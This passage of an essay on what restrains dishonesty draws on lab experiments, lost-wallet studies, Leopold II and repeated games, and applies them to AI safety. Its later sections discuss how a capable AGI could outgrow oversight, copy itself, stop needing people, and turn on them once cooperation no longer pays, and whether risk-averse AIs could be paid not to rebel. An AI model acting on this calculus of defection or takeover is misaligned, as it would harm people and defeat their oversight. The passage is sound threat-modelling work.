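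Larger sums made little difference. The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Abeler and colleagues found that each extra dollar was associated with a fall of 0.005 on their scale when they compared different studies, but a rise of 0.003 when they compared treatments within the same study. They conclude that even higher stakes would be unlikely to make everyone lie, but data on stakes of up to $50 cannot support much confidence about that, or show what people would do for $50,000. A straight-line projection of the within-study figure would have everyone lying once the stakes rose by about $255.

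An average of 0.234 could mean that about a quarter of people lie as much as they can or that most people lie a little. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, tried to separate the number of liars from the size of their lies, using 44,050 choices from more than 550 experiments. They included two tasks besides dice and coins. In the matrix task, participants solve number puzzles, mark their own work and claim payment for each solution. In the sender–receiver game, one participant advises another on which of two options pays better, and false advice usually earns the adviser more at the other's expense.

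| Task | The lie | People who lied | Share of the possible gain taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Reporting a win after a losing toss | About 30% | 31% |
| Die roll | Reporting a higher number | At most 52% | 30% |
| Matrix | Claiming unsolved puzzles | 48% | 17% |
| Sender–receiver | Giving false advice | 51% | 51% |

The die-roll estimate assumes that nobody falsely reports a one, the worst outcome. About 17 percent of rolls should be ones, so if only 8 percent of participants report a one, roughly 53 percent of those who rolled it must have reported something else. This is an upper bound on the rate of lying in the whole group because people who roll a one have the most to gain by lying.

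Glaucon was therefore partly right. When lying is safe, up to half of people do it, and many of them would presumably have told the truth if someone had been checking. But many liars take less than they could, which makes no sense for a ruthless agent. In the matrix task, nearly half of the participants lied, yet together they claimed only 17 percent of the money they could have taken. Concern for the victim also seems to matter. In sender–receiver games, the share of false messages fell by one percentage point for each extra dollar that a lie cost the other person, regardless of how much the liar stood to gain.

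Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, and students made up 63 percent of the observations, so the exact percentages deserve caution. Fewer people lied in field experiments (26 percent) than in laboratories (49 percent), and a gap of 15 points remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in tasks and participants. If people behaved well in laboratories because they felt watched, we would expect the opposite. Suspicion of being watched probably did play some part, though. People lied less in experiments that misled them about the procedure, perhaps because they guessed that someone was secretly keeping track.

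People seem to care whether a lie looks suspicious, even when it is safe. Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants. Some drew from an urn and won money if they reported the right outcome. When the share of winning draws rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won is easier to believe when most draws win. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could see the true outcome. People lied less, even though a double-blind procedure ensured that they would face no consequences for lying.

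The paper concludes that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest. Neither wish had anything to do with fines or lost jobs, so both belong to c in the inequality. But in the experiments the researcher still hears the claim and may doubt it, whereas Glaucon's ring would leave nobody to form an opinion. People with the ring would probably cheat more than these participants did, which favors Glaucon's side.

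### Lost wallets

A stranger tells a hotel receptionist that he found a wallet around the corner, asks her to take care of it, and hurries out without leaving his name. The wallet is a clear plastic case containing a key, a grocery list, three business cards with an email address and sometimes cash. The receptionist could keep it without much risk.

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (*Civic honesty around the globe*, 2019) staged this scene 17,303 times in 355 cities across 40 countries, at hotels, banks, museums, post offices and police stations. They counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days. Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those containing the local equivalent of $13.45. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries.

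In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Reporting rates there were 46 percent without money, 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one. When 299 members of the public predicted the American results, their average guesses were 73, 65 and 55 percent, in the same order. The average guesses of 279 leading academic economists were 69, 69 and 66 percent. Only 18 percent of the public and 29 percent of the economists correctly predicted that the rate would rise with the money. Most people apparently believe something like the opportunity explanation about strangers, and here it led them to the wrong prediction.

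Cohn and colleagues tested whether fear of punishment explained the result, but security cameras, onlookers and differences in state lost-property laws did not account for the effect of money. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of their cash, so employees were not pocketing it before returning them. The results fit better with concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief. Wallets with a key, which is valuable to the owner but useless to the finder, came back 9.2 percentage points more often than identical wallets without one. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

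This second finding suggests changing the cashier example, which used a fixed aversion to stealing of 4. A fixed aversion can prevent a small theft but not a sufficiently large one. The wallet results fit an aversion that grows with the sum, and at least up to $94 it seems to have grown faster than the temptation.

The study is weaker as a measure of how many people steal. Employees gained nothing by failing to email the owner of an empty wallet, and may just have been lazy. Of the wallets with $94.15, 28 percent went unreported, so that is roughly the most that employees could have stolen, and some of those wallets may have been sitting in a drawer. The employees were also less anonymous than the wearer of the ring, because they were at work and the stranger who handed over the wallet had seen their faces. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, suggests that employees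 may have been following the example of the stranger, who had visibly chosen not to keep the money.

Later researchers have mostly disputed the figures for China, which had the lowest reporting rate. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Yang and colleagues in 2023, with a mixed outcome. Yang's team dropped wallets in China and recorded whether anyone sent an email and whether the team could recover the wallets. The email rate was close to the original, but they recovered far more wallets than that rate would suggest. They argued that people in collectivist cultures may show honesty by keeping a wallet safe for its owner. A key finding was that a city's collectivism predicted safekeeping but not emailing. Some of the original team criticized that finding in a published reply, which the blog post *A bizarre failure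 in the review process at PNAS* (2024) quotes.

Part of the trouble may be email, which ordinary people in China seldom use. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China...*, left 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai, with a code that opened the messaging app WeChat. People reported 59.3 percent of them, against 7 percent of the moneyless wallets in the original study, though the researchers warn against comparing the two directly because the designs differed. In a separate survey, they found that Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam when a wallet was empty than when it held a lot of money. If people elsewhere feel the same, suspicion might explain some of the effect that the original team attributed to conscience.

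These criticisms seriously weaken the ranking of countries, but they weaken the evidence for the effect of money much less. The researchers randomly assigned the sums within each country, and an unfamiliar means of contact would have lowered the rate for wallets both with and without money.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Even the best-paid participant in these studies earned too little to buy much. Rulers have had larger temptations, but a cruel ruler and a mild one usually differ in character as well as in opportunity. Leopold II is a useful case because the same man ruled two countries at once under very different constraints.

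Leopold II became king of the Belgians in 1865 and reigned until his death in 1909. Under the Belgian constitution, his official acts took effect only if a minister also signed them, and the ministers answered to parliament. During his reign, Belgium restricted child labor, gave all adult men the vote and introduced compensation for industrial accidents. Leopold was not the main force behind these reforms, but he tolerated them, and Belgians had little to fear from him.

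For years he also looked for a colony. In 1885 the major powers recognized him personally as sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium, where he governed by decree with no parliament. He never went there. His state claimed most of the land and whatever grew on it, and when world demand for rubber soared in the 1890s, its agents forced villagers to gather it. They took women hostage until the men met their quotas and burned villages that resisted. Soldiers cut off hands, often to prove that they had not wasted bullets. Nobody took a census until 1924, and estimates of the population loss range from about one million to more than ten million.

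All three obstacles were missing in the Congo. The gains from rubber were enormous. Distance hid the abuses, and Leopold paid for favorable press coverage. No court had authority over him. Belgium took the territory from him in 1908, only after missionaries, the British consul Roger Casement and the campaigner E. D. Morel had made the abuses widely known. Before the handover, his staff burned much of the state's archive. He was still king and very rich when he died in 1909.

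Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo during the same years, so a difference in character cannot explain why the two countries fared so differently. His restraint in Belgium came largely from the constitution, but the countries also differed in other ways. Many Europeans of his class cared little about the suffering of Africans, so harming the Congolese may have troubled him less. He also needed the cooperation of Belgians more than that of the Congolese. And his example cannot tell us how many other people would have done the same, because he sought out the Congo rather than inheriting it as he did the Belgian throne.

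### Power over other people's pay

An experiment can give power to people who did not seek it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader chose how to divide money with anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. Compared with the default option, a second option gave the leader slightly less and the followers more. A third, which the researchers considered antisocial, gave the leader 50 more points and the followers 60 fewer in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 more points and the followers 180 fewer.

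The researchers treated both extra followers and extra options as power. They estimated the following chances that a leader would choose an antisocial division:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders in this study broke no rule, because the instructions listed every option. In a second study, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the antisocial option, and everyone heard the result. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who each made five decisions in each of three stages. Partway through, 72 of them received two more followers and, later, the extra option. The estimated chance that one of these leaders would behave antisocially in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 percent. Among the other leaders, it stayed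 between 13 and 15 percent.

Many leaders broke a standard they had just endorsed. Among leaders who had rejected the antisocial option in the poll, only 19 percent of those with more power never chose it after their power began to grow, compared with 47 percent of those with less power over the same period. Leaders earned $59 on average, a considerable sum for a student. People who scored high on a personality test of honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too.

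Bendahan and colleagues think that power makes violating a norm feel less bad, which would mean that c itself falls. But their design allows a simpler explanation. The fourth option tripled the leader's possible gain, so it raised G. Adding followers spread the same loss over more people. In the second study, the antisocial option cut a single follower's pay from 70 points to 10, but with three followers, it cut each one's pay only from 70 to 50. Taking a little from each of three people may feel less bad than taking a lot from one. Leaders could therefore have behaved worse without any change in their scruples, because they had an option that was more profitable or that hurt each follower less.

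Later meta-analyses support a link between power and misconduct, though not a universal one. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with higher status, meaning more respect from others, behaved less unethically. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of a temporary feeling of power on helpful behavior. The effect varied with how visible the behavior was and with the type of appeal.

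These results are compatible. A measure of helpfulness can miss misconduct, since a manager who pads his expenses may still give generously to a colleague's leaving present. Many experiments also create only a brief feeling of power by asking people to remember or imagine being in charge, which gives them no new way to profit and doesn't change their chances of getting caught. If power leads to misconduct mainly by creating opportunities for it, we would expect imagined power to have a weak effect and control over real money to have a stronger one.

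### Who ends up with power

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to want power to get it, so powerful people may behave badly because of who they already were. For example, suppose 20 out of every 100 people would abuse a post with no oversight. A lottery among all 100 would pick an abuser 20 percent of the time. Now suppose that 30 percent of the would-be abusers apply for the post, but only 10 percent of everyone else. The applicants would be 6 abusers and 8 others, so a random choice among them would pick an abuser 43 percent of the time, more than double the lottery's rate, even though nobody's character has changed.

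Some evidence supports this kind of selection. *Cheating at the Top* notes that dominance, a tendency to assert oneself over others, plays a crucial role in getting power, and reports that it explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. Other researchers think power mainly brings out traits people already have. *Out of Control!?* cites an experiment by Wisse and Rus in which people who experienced power behaved more antisocially when they focused on themselves as individuals than when they focused on their ties to others. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology summarized work by Lamprinakos and colleagues in which power could raise or lower cheating, depending on what people had been thinking about cheating beforehand.

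Selection cannot explain the Swiss results, because chance decided who became a leader. But opportunity does not explain everything, since people who are equally free from punishment still act differently, as United Nations diplomats in New York did when they could all ignore their parking fines. Selection and opportunity also reinforce each other, because ambitious people with few scruples seek out positions where nobody can check them, and can then take more.

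Lack of opportunity therefore explains far from all of the restraint people show over small, hidden temptations. Participants in Abeler's studies left most of the money unclaimed even though they had nothing to fear. Lack of opportunity explains more where someone has large and unaccountable power, but the evidence there is weaker because the laboratory sums are modest and the historical cases involve unusual people. Constitutions, audits and courts are all built on the assumption that some people would abuse such power, and Leopold's career suggests that this assumption is sound.

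### What happens when the agent is more capable

Limits on opportunity are very useful for AI safety because they don't depend on the agent's motives. Even a brain-like AGI that felt no discomfort about taking the umbrella would leave it alone if it had only the night porter's chances to take it. Developers can keep a weak system in roughly that position by giving it little access, checking its work and switching it off when it misbehaves.

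Each of these obstacles weakens as an AI becomes more capable. A system that can run a company or a laboratory has far more to gain from ruthlessness than one that answers letters. Few people may be able to follow its work, which would make it less likely to be caught. If it can copy itself, shutting down one copy is a mild punishment as long as the others keep pursuing the same goals.

An AGI that can be copied and run faster than a human would also encounter rare opportunities more often. Suppose a person comes across a safe and very profitable opportunity to cheat once in ten years. A thousand copies of an AGI doing similar work at ten times human speed would come across about a thousand a year. A ruthless agent would take any it calculated to be worthwhile, and a single large one might put it beyond punishment.

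People can reduce an AGI's opportunities by improving their checks and limiting what any one system controls. Lack of opportunity would therefore keep restraining an AGI only as long as these measures kept pace with its abilities, and it is hard to see why they would do so indefinitely once it understood its own work much better than its overseers did. Some leaders in the Swiss experiment had another restraint when their power grew, which was their own reluctance. With three followers and four options, about one in five still turned down the extra money, which an agent without that reluctance would have had no reason to do.

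## Dependence on other people

Dependence on other people may explain much ordinary decency. Even Leopold II needed officers, soldiers, ships' crews and bankers to rule the Congo, and they would have left if he had cheated them often enough. Nobody can live, work or rule alone, so a person who exploits others loses more in the long run than he gains. In the inequality for breaking a rule, dependence mainly raises F, the future cooperation that an agent loses when others stop trusting it.

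However, dependence protects the people being depended on only if they can refuse, leave or fight back. Otherwise, others can get their work without their goodwill. Leopold's state depended on Congolese villagers for all its rubber, and it forced them to collect it by taking hostages.

### How dependence deters exploitation

Suppose a baker buys flour from a miller every week, and one week he pays for ten sacks but takes eleven. If the miller notices, he may refuse to sell to the baker the following week. This is direct reciprocity, in which the victim himself retaliates against the cheat. It deters the baker only if he expects to need that miller again.

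The miller may also complain at the market, so that other suppliers start counting their sacks. By damaging the baker's reputation, one theft harms dealings even with people the baker has never met, but only if they hear about it.

The miller may instead sell to someone else. Partner choice requires only a better offer elsewhere, not anger or retaliation. It can make people more than fair, since a baker who competes for good flour has a reason to pay early and round up the bill. He lacks that reason if he is the only buyer in the valley.

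Now suppose the baker has three large sons who break the windows of anyone who crosses him. No single neighbor dares to refuse him, but twenty can act together. Such joint punishment adds to L, the punishment that follows discovery, and it works as long as the group is stronger than the bully and its members will share the risk.

### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

Game theorists study direct reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or cheat without seeing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by cheating whatever the other player does, so two ruthless consequentialists would both cheat and get 1 point each.

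Suppose instead that they play indefinitely, and that each cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats forever. Each multiplies a payoff by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for every round of delay. (The same number can stand for the chance that there will be another round.) A player who always cooperates then expects

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

while one who cheats immediately expects

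5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so the condition is

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A player who cheats gains 2 points now, because he gets 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 points in every later round, because he gets 1 instead of 3. When d is 0.5, the later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2 and cancels the gain. When d is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14.

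Neither player needs to like the other or feel bad about cheating (c is zero throughout), so two ruthless agents could deal honestly with each other for life.

The result shows that cooperation can last, but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual cheating is also stable, because a player who starts cooperating alone only loses by it. The argument also fails if both players know which round will be the last. Nothing deters them from cheating in that round, so they will cheat whatever happened in the round before. That means nothing deters cheating in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

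### What people do in repeated games

People do respond to the prospect of dealing with each other again. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a computer decided at random after each round whether the pair would continue, and the players knew the odds. The table shows how many cooperated in the opening round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

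| Conditions | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation cannot sustain cooperation | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Retaliation can sustain cooperation | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperating pays even with an unreliable partner | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The last row covers games in which cooperating has the higher expected payoff even if the partner is as likely to cheat from the start as to cooperate until cheated. With the payoffs above, this requires a discount factor of at least 0.6.

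So repetition helps, but about half of the players still began by cheating even where cooperation could have lasted. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that economists are wrong to assume that people will cooperate whenever they can sustain it. Two-thirds of the choices came from papers that one or both of them had co-written, but the main results held when they used only other researchers' data.

Their earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), gives a less flattering picture of human nature. In it, 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. When the threat of retaliation was too weak to sustain cooperation, 29 percent opened by cooperating in games that began within the first ten rounds of play, but only 5.5 percent did after more than 110 rounds. In the most favorable condition, where cheating a cooperator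 earned 50 points instead of the 48 for cooperating, players opened by cooperating 85 percent of the time.

The die-roll studies found no similar increase in dishonesty when people reported many times. One likely reason for the difference is that cheating in the cooperation game breaks no rule and often protects the player from being exploited. The cooperation experiments are good evidence that people cooperate more when they have future benefits to lose, but poor evidence about how people feel about lying or stealing.

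These experiments also leave out most of what makes people depend on each other in ordinary life. The players were anonymous, earned about $26 on average, and could neither gossip nor choose their partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite work by Duffy and Ochs in which cooperation rose with experience when partners stayed together, but not when they changed at random. Changing partners would matter less in a village, where a cheat's next partner has usually heard about him.

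### Foragers who restrain bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that joint punishment kept our ancestors fairly equal. In a 1993 survey of 48 small societies, he described how people criticized or ridiculed a man who tried to dominate them, ignored his orders, moved away from him or drove him out, and occasionally killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers together dominate the would-be leader.

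Richard Lee recorded an extreme case among the !Kung of the Kalahari. After a man named /Twi had killed three people, the community ambushed him in daylight. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility.

Critics of Boehm mainly object that recent foragers are an uncertain guide to people who lived tens of thousands of years ago. Some foragers, such as the fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, had nobles and slaves. Joint punishment is also hard to explain if people are ruthless consequentialists, because attacking a killer is dangerous and each person would prefer to let the neighbors do it. The !Kung reduced this problem by having everyone take part, but somebody still had to shoot first. Joint punishment may work as well as it does because many people are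 angry enough to punish a bully at some risk to themselves.

### Needing one's partners

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) give dependence a larger role in their interdependence hypothesis, set out in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. They argue that early humans came to rely on getting food together. If it takes two hunters to bring down an antelope, each has an interest in keeping the other healthy and willing, and a hunter who takes all the meat will have trouble finding a partner for the next hunt. People who cared about their partners would therefore have eaten better. They suggest that competition between groups later extended these motives, along with shared conventions and norms, to the whole group.

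Experiments with young children fit the first part of this account. Tomasello's laboratory found in 2011 that three-year-olds shared rewards more equally after pulling ropes together to get them than after finding them. Chimpanzees in a similar task showed no such difference.

The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, following Sarah Hrdy, offers a rival account in which the selection pressure acted on infants. Human mothers relied on others to help raise their children, so babies who were good at winning care and attention from several adults were more likely to survive. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, accept part of this account and try to combine it with their own. Evidence from living people can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that human children will be unusually cooperative.

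Either way, dependence would explain why people have social motives, but it wouldn't mean that each decent act is a calculation about future partners. A hunter who has come to care about his companion will share the meat even if they will never hunt together again. His restraint then comes from c, and F only explains how his species acquired it.

### Strangers one will never meet again

A motorist eats alone at a diner 800 miles from home and leaves a tip. He won't need the waitress to serve him again, and nobody he knows will hear about the tip. If he were decent only because he depended on other people, he would keep the money. The hotel receptionists who emailed strangers about their lost wallets were also unlikely to deal with them again.

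A ruthless agent that depends on other people has a reason to cooperate with them, but we should expect it to cheat whenever it would gain by cheating. Dependence can therefore explain why the baker and the miller trade honestly for years, but not why people don't cheat when neither reciprocity nor reputation matters.

Some evolutionary psychologists reply that people treat every encounter as one that might be repeated. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby tested this idea in 2011 with simulated agents that could not be sure whether they would meet a partner again. Natural selection favored agents that cooperated even when they had evidence that they would not, because an agent loses much more by giving up a lasting partnership than by cooperating once with someone it never meets again.

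The payoffs used earlier show why. Suppose the partner will cooperate until cheated, and that d is 0.9 in a lasting relationship. Cheating a lasting partner loses 30 − 14 = 16 points, while cooperating with a passing stranger loses 5 − 3 = 2. If q is the chance that the relationship will last, cooperating is better when 16q > 2(1 − q), that is, when q is above 1/9.

This account plausibly explains why people might be generous to strangers, but it fits two kinds of mind. The motorist might actually estimate a one-in-nine chance of needing the waitress. Better information would then make him stingier, and a very well-informed agent would cheat every passing stranger. More probably, he knows he won't be back but feels that leaving without a tip would be mean. Evolution would then have given people this feeling because their ancestors had some chance of needing a stranger later.

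Laboratory evidence does not clearly favor either version. The players whose cooperation fell to 5.5 percent quickly dropped any general habit of treating partners as lasting. But in *Facing the Grim Truth*, where people played the repeated game against robots, some showed a persistent bias toward cooperation. Cognitive ability predicted how many errors people made, while noncognitive differences predicted the bias. This suggests that the bias was more than a failure to work out the best strategy.

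### Whether trade and law would restrain AIs

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, thinks AIs could live peacefully with people for the same reason that people with different goals live with each other. In an online exchange with Byrnes, he imagined an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it steals, people may shut it down, and it will make no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can earn money and buy wire. So he would give AIs a carefully chosen set of rights and write the rules so that most agents, whatever their goals, do better by following them.

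Barnett thinks people rarely scheme mainly because scheming rarely works. When it starts to work, more people do it, as happened when students found they could hand in essays written by ChatGPT, and institutions then have to adapt. He thinks property and contracts arose because they helped people coordinate, and that people later came to want to respect them. He expects rational AIs facing similar problems to acquire similar motives.

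In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers it a misconception that an agent who cooperates in the 95 percent of situations where cooperating benefits it will also cooperate in the other 5 percent. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a ruthless AI handles 1,000 contracts, and honesty is the profitable policy in 950 of them. It calculates whether to be honest each time, so it has no habit of honesty to carry over to the other 50.

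Barnett need not deny this, since he hopes that good laws will shrink the 5 percent. Byrnes doubts that laws could shrink it enough. He suspects that most people have no idea how often they could get away with fraud, because they have never spent months looking for ways to do it, whereas a ruthless AI would look for them. He also thinks Barnett takes honest enforcement for granted. By his estimate, about 1 percent of people are sociopaths, and the other 99 percent want to follow norms for their own sake and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. In a society of ruthless agents, the police, judges and tax inspectors would take bribes too.

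They also disagree about bargaining. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational states go to war when they fail to find a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Byrnes replies that the deal may amount to extortion. If AIs could win a war against people with few losses, a settlement both sides preferred to war could leave people with almost nothing.

Barnett expects that people would become easier to harm as their power declined, but that AIs would also have less reason to harm them, much as hunter-gatherers seldom get in anyone's way today. The comparison is not reassuring, because hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and states that only wanted the land. He adds that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and trade, but so could hunter-gatherers. He also says that AIs might protect weaker agents because they expect to be the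 weaker ones someday, but AIs could agree to protect outdated AIs without including humans.

Barnett's argument is stronger for AIs of roughly human ability that live among many others and under laws that people can enforce. Byrnes's argument is stronger once an AI can find crimes that would benefit it on balance, or once AIs enforce the laws. AIs that needed each other might still keep their agreements with each other, as the two ruthless players did, but that gives them no reason to keep agreements with us.

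### Paying AIs not to rebel

If a ruthless AI cooperates only while it benefits from doing so, developers could try to make cooperation benefit it more reliably. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose paying AIs for their work and training them to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

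Their main example uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The first $100 adds 0.63 to its utility, and the next $100 adds only 0.23. Its total utility cannot exceed 1, however much wealth it gains.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is worth about 0.5. Suppose it also thinks people are 51 percent likely to keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It prefers to cooperate when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, so x must be at least about $394. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a wage of roughly 10 cents a day is enough. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half of the universe to cooperate.

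Forethought suggests that the same attitude to risk may be one of the main reasons so few people attempt world conquest. This seems reasonable, since a colonel with a house, a pension and two children has a lot to lose in a failed coup, and there is a limit to how much he would enjoy the wealth from a successful one. But his attitude to risk doesn't explain why he returns a lost wallet when he could keep it with little risk.

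Byrnes does not think this can replace decency. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that a ruthless AGI that is averse to getting caught "will just wait until it has a really good plan". MacAskill and Thornley, who propose making deals with AIs, accept a version of this point. Their proposal works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, and an AI nearly certain to win would rebel. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, paying them to reveal any misalignment and help align their successors.

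In the comments on the same post, Byrnes raises another problem with that help. Suppose people ask a risk-averse AI how to protect the world from a rogue superintelligence. If they must understand and approve every plan, the AI has reason to offer one that sounds good over a better one they might reject. If they let it act without checking, it can earn or take money elsewhere, and the small wage they pay it no longer influences it.

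Thornley answers the first half by proposing that people pay the AI for doing as they asked, whether or not they adopt its plan, and add a bonus later if they survive and judge the work good. He admits that the bonus would be a weak incentive. An AI with $500 is already 99.3 percent of the way to its maximum utility, so no bonus would persuade it to accept even a 0.7 percent chance of losing the $500. He suggests that a smaller wage might make the bonus a stronger incentive.

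This reply is fairly convincing for an AI that people still control. It does not remove the second half of the difficulty, and it assumes that the training works. Thornley agrees that the AI would have to stay risk-averse in situations very different from those in its training. It would also have to trust its employers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that AIs are not currently entitled to pursue their own goals, so developers would need to build a record of paying what they promised.

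### How long an AGI would need people

At first, a brain-like AGI would depend heavily on people. It would run on chips that wear out, in buildings that need cooling. Its electricity would come from power stations and lines that human crews repair, so if it killed those crews, it would soon lose power. Barnett expects this dependence to make an attack self-defeating in the near term, and he is probably right.

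The AGI would stop needing people for physical work once robots could mine, build and repair well enough to make their own replacements and keep the chip factories running. Nobody knows when that will be. Companies already want such robots and would pay for the AGI's help in designing them, so it could bring the date closer without scheming.

An AGI could stop needing human goodwill much earlier. It could hire technicians through a company whose owner they never met, and pay them with money it had earned or stolen. It would need only some people, so it could treat the rest as badly as Leopold's agents treated the villagers. Hospitals, banks and armies might also come to rely on the AGI, until people had more to lose from ending the relationship than the AGI did.

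The usual checks on cheating would also weaken. An AGI that committed fraud might start again under a new name, although people who learned that many systems were copies of it could hold one copy's crimes against all of them. Customers could not easily leave if no other system was nearly as good. People could punish the AGI together only if their combined power exceeded that of the AGI and its copies.

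Suppose the AGI's dealings with people had the payoffs of the repeated game, and d was the chance that it would still need them in the next round. It would have reason to cheat once d fell below one half. If it could foresee a definite last round, it might have reason to turn on people earlier, while they still believed it needed them, so looking further ahead can make takeover more attractive. Until then, it would have good reason to honor its contracts, and its developers could not tell from its good record whether it would keep honoring them afterward.

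## Short planning horizons

A lieutenant in a small republic could spend twenty years doing favors for other officers and getting his friends into command of the right regiments, and then seize the presidency, but hardly any lieutenant tries. One explanation is that people look only a few steps ahead and care little about payoffs that are decades away. The presidency is a very large gain (G in the inequality for breaking a rule), but it is too distant to motivate him as much as a quiet evening at home.

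On the whole, people who look further ahead seem to behave better. We would expect the opposite if short horizons were the main reason for decent behavior.

### How far people look and how much they care

Search depth is the number of steps a person thinks ahead before acting. Discounting is giving a payoff less weight because it comes later. The lieutenant might see exactly how a plot would unfold but not care about anything so distant, just as many smokers know what cigarettes may do to them in thirty years but keep smoking. Or he might care a great deal about where he will be at fifty but have no idea what to do about it this week.

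Psychologists measure planning depth with puzzles and games. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, players trace a path through a grid on their phones, collecting gems without passing through any point twice. In some grids, a player can head for the nearest gem each time, which takes a depth of one. In others, that leads to a dead end, so the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead.

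Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a board game in which two players each try to place four pieces in a row. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model quickly scores a position based on its patterns of pieces, then searches through the more promising continuations. It matched people best when it planned four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Only the first few moves of these plans were concrete.

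Over five sessions of practice, 30 participants gained about one move of planning depth and 90 points of playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. They found the same trend in 1,000 users of a mobile version. The absolute depth estimates may be too high, since the participants' own accounts and some earlier studies suggested shallower planning, and the model gave lower estimates when it could stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change. For games that people have never played, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes a model with a shallower search than this one.

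Six moves can take the lieutenant far if each one is as large as "go to staff college" rather than as small as placing a piece on a board. A planner also doesn't have to follow every line to its end, because it can estimate the value of what lies beyond the point where it stops searching. The lieutenant might collect powerful friends just because powerful friends have been useful before. Shallow search makes elaborate plots hard to invent, but a planner can still gain power through a series of obvious steps.

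To measure discounting, researchers usually offer people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, $100 due in fifteen years is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁵, or about $21, today, compared with about $86 at a factor of 0.99. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) reports broadly similar patterns in such choices across 61 countries.

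*Universal time preference* combines many studies into a single patience score for each country. People in English-speaking countries and in central and northern Europe generally score as very patient. If shortsightedness kept people honest, we might expect more dishonesty in these countries, but Switzerland and Norway had some of the highest reporting rates in the lost-wallet study. Both are also rich and well governed, so this is only weak evidence against that idea. Studies that follow individuals provide better evidence.

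### Impatient boys and later crime

In 1966, 13-year-olds across the Stockholm area were asked at school whether they would rather have the equivalent of $138 now or $1,380 in five years. Waiting is the better choice for anyone with a yearly discount factor above 0.63.

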